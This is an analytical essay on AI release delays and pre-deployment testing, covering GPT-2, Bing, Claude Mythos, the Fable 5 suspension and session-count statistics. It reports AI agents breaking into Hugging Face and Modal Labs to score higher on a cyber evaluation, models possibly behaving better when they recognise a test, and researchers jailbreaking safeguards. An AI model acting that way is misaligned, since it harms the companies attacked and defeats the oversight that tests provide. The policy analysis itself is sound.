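Evidence is useful only if the decision can still change. Tests of the 777X revealed a weak engine seal before the aircraft had carried any passengers, so GE could redesign the part. The later years of the wait for spot bitcoin funds also produced plenty of data, but the SEC kept rejecting the funds until it lost in court.

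A regulator can also keep the power to reverse its decision after release, but reversal is costly once an activity is under way. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reconsider. Such a commitment gives it more reason to settle its doubts before release.

Finally, *the product must stay the same* for earlier evidence to apply to it. British reports about practolol concerned the same molecule that American patients would have taken. Carpenter and Ezell stress that a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients only if the product and the experiences are comparable. On the 737 MAX, Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful after first mentioning it to the FAA, so what officials had learned in the early meetings applied to a weaker system.

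AI models are even easier to change. Developers and customers can alter a model by training it further or building it into other software. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator may approve the original without seeing the modified version. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that audits before release are difficult because capabilities change so quickly. By the time a regulator has watched one model for several months, many people may be using a different one.

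## What has happened when AI models were held back from release?

AI developers have delayed a few releases since 2019, and in 2026 the US government began delaying them too. These waits were much shorter than those for drugs or aircraft.

| Model | Dates | Length | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Almost nine months | Anyone could use the smaller versions; a few research groups had the full one |
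| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | About seven months | OpenAI, its outside testers and, from February, some users of Microsoft's Bing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | Nine weeks until a similar model with safeguards went on sale | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 | From 26 June 2026 | A few weeks, by OpenAI's estimate | Customers cleared by the government |

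### Early delays

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abuse, so it published only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. GPT-2 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters, so OpenAI could pause between releases but couldn't withdraw a version it had already published.

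The delay produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the largest version already public, so releasing it seemed unlikely to add much risk. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts. When it released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But two recent graduates of Brown University had published an imitation in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so people could largely get what OpenAI was withholding elsewhere for roughly the last ten weeks of the delay.

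OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model further in response. The company said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

Microsoft, however, had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February. Within days, users found that the chatbot could become threatening in long conversations, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft admitted it hadn't fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment, and it limited conversations to five exchanges. Months of expert testing had reduced a danger the testers were looking for, but this problem came to light only after ordinary users tried the chatbot.

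Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also held back its first model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

### Claude Mythos and the time to repair software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

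Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before criminals had an equally capable model. The delay was therefore meant mainly to give others time to prepare, although Anthropic also needed to build safeguards for a later public release.

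The software developer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which people compared the announcement to the withholding of GPT-2. Early results suggest the danger was real. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

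Preparation went more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in such software as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious, which suggests that about 3,900 of the flagged flaws were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

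Even if all 75 patches came after the announcement in April, fixing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and much of that time remained. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculates that maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws of all severities that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

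In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been fixed and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since attackers could exploit them. But outsiders can't check its figures until the repairs are finished, so they have to take the main evidence that the delay was useful partly on trust.

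Some of the preparation didn't depend on the restricted model. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. A company can repair its own software as soon as it finds a flaw, whereas an open-source maintainer first has to receive and understand a stranger's report. A longer delay would help the maintainers only if they also had more people or better tools.

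Keeping the model restricted was difficult too. An unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch, according to a headline in VKTR. A small group of partners can't repair the world's software, but each additional partner makes unauthorised access more likely.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release theirs without safeguards.

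### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary procedure for models that are good at hacking. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

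A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The 30 days are a maximum, so the government could finish in a week. They come before the model's release to partners, though, so the public may wait longer. The order has no provision for a model that performs alarmingly well on the tests. It explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so on paper a developer could skip the tests or release its model regardless of the results.

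The rest of the order is about preparation. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize defending their own computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse that would check reported software flaws and coordinate patches. Compared with 30 days of testing, these measures more directly address the bottleneck that Project Glasswing had exposed.

The stated aim was to protect national security without "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways the voluntary approach could fail. Major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Details of the models and of software flaws would also accumulate in government systems, making those systems a target for attackers.

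In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. Liu also points out that the order has no published criteria for trusted partners. A company that wants early access to protect its systems can't find out whether it qualifies.

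There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do. The criteria for partners, however, could be public without weakening any test. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres check the benchmark and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria. The extra check would add expertise as well as delay.

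### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model for general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Approved partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the general release was Fable 5, which has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

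Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with one success per 330 hours of similar effort, and a popular model will attract far more effort than that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial.

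Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on them in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. But outsiders had no published threshold for judging whether they had become good enough in that week.

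On 12 June the government issued an export control ordering Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. It could do this within hours because the models ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled, whereas a developer can't recall an open-weight model this way.

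The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration. Those two models remained available, so if Anthropic is right, the suspension didn't stop anyone from doing what the report described.

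The government may have feared that attackers would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous reports of concern that a group linked to China might use it to reach the abilities of Mythos. A fast suspension can be sensible before anyone fully understands a problem. The FAA also grounded the 787 quickly, but it was responding to two battery failures that everyone could see, while Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

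Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the 19-day suspension led to only a small improvement.

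Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different kind of reason for letting the model return, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. These promises may be useful, but other developers can't learn from them what a model has to do to stay on the market.

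The main complaint of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but it thinks even that would be better in some respects, because a formal regulator has to give technical reasons and a company can challenge them. It wants Congress to write clear limits into law.

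Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test the safeguards before the launch. But it does give developers reason to worry that cooperating beforehand may not protect them from a sudden order afterwards.

Anthropic objected that there was no transparent legal process and that the evidence didn't justify recalling a product used by so many people. It didn't object to the government having the power to stop a release. Two days before the order, Amodei had written that the authorities should block or reverse the release of powerful models that don't meet high safety standards, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

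One useful result of the dispute was a draft scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its criteria are how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

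People need a scale like this even to agree on what happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate claim, made shortly after the launch, that a hacker had beaten Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. When Anthropic published a fuller version of the scale, it asked governments and researchers to criticise where it had drawn the lines. If they can agree on where the lines belong, a regulator could say in advance which discoveries justify taking a model offline.

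### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American AI company to do so in advance. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy.

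The limited preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback, and that the customer list was due to grow the following week. The government wanted to keep the model's hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states while it worked out the procedure that the June order had called for.

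OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, about the strongest of the three models in the series, says the company had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Many processors work at once, so this took far less calendar time. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the components of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the most serious level on its own scale of cyber risk. Human testers were to continue for about two more weeks.

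OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Approved customers can show this because they notice when the model refuses a reasonable request. They are much less likely to show how a criminal would misuse the model, which was the government's concern, because the government and OpenAI chose them, unlike later users, for being trustworthy. Evidence about misuse therefore had to come from the hired testers.

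OpenAI's description of the preview includes results from its own tests but none from the government's. The company accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release, which it expected in the following weeks. It objected to making such a process permanent because the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users and those who defend computer systems.

Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan were more worried about the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or clear limits on the government's power. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could favour some companies over others, and a rejected customer couldn't show that the government had made a mistake. The government had had only three weeks since the June order to invent a procedure, but that doesn't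 explain why it couldn't publish the reasons for its decisions.

GPT-5.6 also showed how short the head start from Mythos had been. Eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI described Sol as competitive with it on one test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while using about a third as much output. OpenAI also had safeguards and a limited release, so defenders still had some protection. Without those measures, Anthropic's caution could have given defenders a head start of at most 80 days.

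### The summer framework and the dispute over British tests

In July AI agents broke into the computer systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents acted on their own to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden". Because the harm came from a test, holding a model back from the public wouldn't have prevented it. More testing could even lead to more of these accidents unless developers isolate the tests better.

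*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing a White House official, that the government completed its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by the August deadline. Officials were already discussing the next steps with others. Testing only for hacking may be a sensible start, but it does not protect against other kinds of harm, such as the erratic behaviour Bing's users discovered in 2023.

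A dispute then arose over who should test new models first. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and given it only to a set of American organisations.

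A senior American official said the aim was to make US systems secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. This makes some sense, because a model that can find flaws in American government systems is more dangerous until those flaws are fixed, and each new tester is another place it could leak from.

But the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when outside testing firms had not found one, so its tests can add to theirs. If two teams each need 30 days and work at the same time, the developer has both results after 30 days. If they take turns, it must wait 60 days for the same evidence or release the model before the second team has finished. The government could get most of the security benefit by starting the British tests as soon as it had repaired its most important systems, rather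 than after a complete review.

By October Anthropic had made its temporary restrictions into a permanent system. Security professionals can now apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, some of which have fewer blocks on hacking-related work than ordinary users face. The public may never get the most dangerous abilities. This approach suits a tool with a few thousand legitimate expert users better than one that everybody needs, and it lets defenders start work immediately.

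### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for some of its own research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Amodei had called for slower AI development in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

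Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't see the pause as a serious threat to its business. That makes the decision less costly than it looks, but it doesn't show whether the pause will make the models safer.

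The pause ends when the filters improve enough, not on a set date. This is an advantage over a fixed hold because the wait can lengthen if the work goes badly, without costing customers unnecessary months if it goes well. But Anthropic both builds the filters and decides when they are good enough, and it earns money from the model only after approving its release. In June it went from having no adequate safeguards to a worldwide launch within a week. The next such decision would be easier to trust if the filters had to pass an outside test, with a pass mark that Anthropic published beforehand.

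Other companies can also release their models in the meantime. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it wants to pace development too. Unless Anthropic's competitors make a similar commitment about releases, its pause can keep its own models from being misused, but it can give defenders at most the time another company takes to catch up.

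## What would a longer delay before public release of AI reveal, and what would it miss?

A month is probably long enough to run the existing tests on a powerful AI model, but not to fix all the software that someone could attack with its help. Testers would also learn little in a month about failures so rare that they appear only when millions of people use the model.

### Tests and repairs

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous at all, so it takes far fewer sessions than a search for rare failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its two kinds of hacking test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 tasks. In the other, it tries to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ten runs of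 the second test with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850 at list prices. Testers can probably finish work on this scale in days.

Designing the tests takes longer. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Testers can't use a test that a model has completed to learn how much further its abilities go, so they need a harder one. AISI's networks also lack active defenders, and when a model gets stuck, testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. A longer delay would give AISI time to build better tests, but AISI could also build them before the next model is finished.

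A developer can also use a delay to repair safeguards, as Anthropic did while Fable 5 was offline. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights (the parameters) of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to finish safety tests and strengthen its security, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so Z.ai's last chance to control how people used it was before release. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run private copies that the developer can't monitor. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can keep repairing safeguards after release. A delay before an open-weight release therefore has more option value, but mainly because test results might lead the developer not to publish the weights.

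### The defenders' head start

The best measurements of defenders' head start come from Project Glasswing and its restricted model, Mythos Preview.

By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. No public count exists of how many flaws the partners have repaired, so outsiders can follow progress only in open-source software.

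By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of which nobody outside Anthropic had checked, and had patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. That is twice the share the Cloud Security Alliance had calculated earlier in the year. If all the patches came in the 209 days after the April announcement, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, and the other 4,458 would take about four years at that pace. It was still early when Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, but the open-source record has improved only slowly since.

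VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's records, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the difference between 217 and 629. The higher figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered Anthropic's report. It is the better measure of protection, because a maintainer's reply makes no difference to an attacker.

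VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it suggests that the danger was exaggerated. It may have been, but we would also expect attackers to have exploited few of these flaws if the head start worked. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

A longer delay would have helped less than faster checking. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. A project that fixed one flaw every two weeks could fix that many in 15 weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, puts the head start at about five months and reported in September that similarly capable models had arrived. An average project could therefore have finished in time if it had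 received all its reports at the start, though some projects received far more than the average. But Anthropic describes human checking as the step that limits the pace, and it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

Skipping the checks moves the work to the maintainers. Cornelißen reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos, and only one, of low severity, was real. In a comparison Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, so maintainers can't rely on the model's ratings to decide what to fix first.

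Smaller programmes have checked more before reporting. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's team checked and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes. That team chose a much easier job than Anthropic's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest maintainers act on good reports.

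A flaw can remain dangerous after its patch is published. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that attackers could use an open-weight model to learn about a flaw from its published fix before users receive the update. Software companies therefore have to deliver patches quickly as well as write them, and delaying the AI model's release doesn't do that for them.

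### What 600,000 clean sessions would show

Suppose 1,000 testers each have 20 sessions a day with a new model for 30 days, the longest period that Executive Order 14409 allows the government. That makes 600,000 sessions. If nothing serious goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of serious failures of 3/600,000, or 1 in 200,000 sessions.

A popular model might have 100 million sessions a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions would then happen about ten times a day, but the testers would probably never see it. Their chance of seeing it at least once is

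1 − e^(−600,000/10,000,000) ≈ 6%

The clean result doesn't even rule out a failure that would happen 500 times a day after release.

| Test | Sessions | 95% upper bound if nothing goes wrong | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers for 30 days | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 testers for 90 days | 1.8 million | 1 in 600,000 | 16% |
| 50,000 testers for 30 days | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |
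| One day of public use | 100 million | 1 in 33 million | Over 99.9% |

Tripling the delay does much less than adding testers. The original 1,000 testers would need more than four years to complete 30 million sessions, while the public would complete that many in about seven hours. With enough computers, developers could also run 30 million sessions in a short time by having another AI model play the user, but a person or program would still have to notice when a session goes wrong. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 600,000 sessions with no reported failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

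The bound can also be wrong because testers use the model differently from the public. Suppose that very long conversations make up 1% of real use but only 1 in 10,000 test sessions. The 600,000 test sessions then include just 60 long conversations. If none of them fails, the failure rate in long conversations could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. That would mean a failure in 1 of every 2,000 real sessions, or 50,000 a day, which is a hundred times the original bound. Microsoft's testers had much the same problem with Bing, because they hadn't expected users to chat with a search engine for hours.

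A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct for that.

Counting sessions is of little use when the harm is a single catastrophe. If society would tolerate one such event in 100 years, and the public runs 100 million sessions a day, the tolerable rate is one in 3.65 trillion sessions. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 11 trillion sessions without a catastrophe. That is 300 years of public use, far longer than any testing period could be. Developers need a different kind of evidence, such as tests showing that the model can't do the dangerous thing even when experts try to make it, or that other safeguards hold when one fails. Forcing a cell to fail would have given Boeing this kind of evidence about the 787's battery.

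### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell have doubts about an FDA for AI, partly because large samples are lacking and customers can easily alter an approved model. They also see a problem in deciding what to test for. A drug trial starts with a particular disease, a dose and an outcome to measure. With frontier AI, people can't yet list all the possible harms, so it is hard to say what tests a model should have to pass.

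The harm may also reach people who never used the product. A drug's side effects mostly affect the patients who take it, who can weigh the risk against the benefit, but someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model has no such choice. One company may also train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service, so a regulator that approves only the first company's work would miss mistakes by the other two.

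Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the approval process from medicine without much change, but they don't rule out approval for AI. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could remove some of the obstacles.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, starts from aircraft regulation instead of drug regulation. A developer would need permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computing. To get it, the developer would have to estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that agreed security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After the experiments, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions for using the model and the safety work that must continue after release.

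This answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's points. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few products to examine. Developers also mostly follow the same sequence of steps. The deployment card limits approval to particular conditions of use, although the regulator would still have to find out when customers ignored them. Because the regulator starts before training, it could do much of its work while the developer is still building the model, and the public might not have to wait much longer.

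Aircraft certification also doesn't need thousands of comparable subjects, as a drug trial does, because engineers can calculate an airliner's failure rate from those of its parts. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model. *Certified Safe* lists two related problems: writing requirements that cover every important danger, and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Until researchers solve these, a regulator could follow the whole procedure and still approve a dangerous model. The scheme would at least force developers to share what they know with the government, which may be the strongest reason for it at present.

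### How long does a delay stay useful?

The head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model, whether from the same developer or from someone else:

head start = min(D, C)

Suppose defenders get access to a model one year before its public release, but attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere after five months. The delay then gives defenders only a five-month head start. For the other seven months, attackers have an equivalent model while most honest users are still waiting for the original.

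An equivalent is most likely to come from an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag as the number of days from when a closed model on public sale first reached a given overall score to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. The best open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Other leading releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind, with no steady trend. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

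The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But it may not be shrinking steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which came out after the models AISI tested.

Barry's estimate also raises doubts about when the Mythos head start ended. Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos Preview six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August, so by that estimate GLM-5.3 was still behind it, although Fasano and colleagues judged the two comparable. The company's own benchmark results, reported by eWeek, may explain the disagreement. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Defenders' advantage may therefore have lasted about five months for finding flaws and longer for the most difficult attacks.

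These lags are mostly counted from a closed model's public release, so a developer that holds its model back can make the lag look shorter even if its rivals are no faster. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but less than three months after Fable 5 went on sale. A delay might also slow rivals down if they train on a public model's answers, which would make C longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

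A useful delay for one model can overlap with the release of the next. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days, and Fable 5.2 was leading the closed models by 3 December. The government's 19-day suspension therefore took up more than a fifth of Fable 5's time as Anthropic's newest public model. If every model had to wait 90 days, users would be roughly one version behind, and much of what testers learned about each version would apply to a model its developer was about to replace. Testers can reuse their methods, but they can't assume that a clean result for Fable 5 holds for Fable 5.1.

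### What the public would give up

During a delay, people can usually keep using the old model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it, though that loss can still be large. If the new model would save users one more minute per session than the old one, and there are 100 million sessions a day, users would lose 50 million hours over a 30-day delay. A developer or regulator should weigh that loss against the harm it expects to prevent in those 30 days, not against all the harm the model might ever do.

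Some users won't keep using the old model while they wait for the new one. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored only three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Users can switch to a model like that, and a few may do so because its safeguards are weaker. A delay can move people from a product with protections to one without them, as with bitcoin investors who used badly run exchanges.

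Large developers can bear the cost more easily. Hiring 1,000 testers for eight hours a day over 30 days at $50 an hour would cost $12 million. That is modest for a company that spends over $100 million on training, the figure *Certified Safe* gave for the most capable models in 2024, but it could use up a start-up's money. A computing threshold would exempt most small companies, though *Certified Safe* says the amount of computing may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

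Early access gives large firms another advantage. Even after Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview in June, most smaller competitors of partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft couldn't use it. Starting with companies whose software is widely used makes sense for security, but the longer the restricted period lasts, the more those companies benefit commercially.

A longer delay also widens the gap between what developers have and what everyone else can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. Outsiders can't study those models or plan for their effects, so public debate may concern abilities that developers surpassed months ago. Developers can narrow the gap without a full release. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a business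 customer's code and returns the results without giving the customer direct access to the model. This gives more defenders a head start, but it doesn't help people who want the model for other work or researchers who want to examine it.

### A schedule based on use

A developer could release a model in stages tied to the number of sessions, rather than choose between a long hold and an immediate release. ETOPS similarly tied longer ocean routes to engine-hours. The figures below illustrate this approach for a model that will eventually have 100 million sessions a day.

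| Stage | Sessions a day | Sessions before the next stage | Time needed | Upper bound if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers | 20,000 | 600,000 | 30 days | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% of users | 1 million | 30 million | 30 days | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% of users | 10 million | 300 million | 30 days | 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone | 100 million | No further stage | No limit | Keeps falling |

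The developer would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, which would warn other developers. An incident would stop the expansion until the developer had found and fixed the cause. The count would then restart for the part of the model that had changed. If people used the model less than expected, the stages would take longer, but fewer people would be exposed in the meantime.

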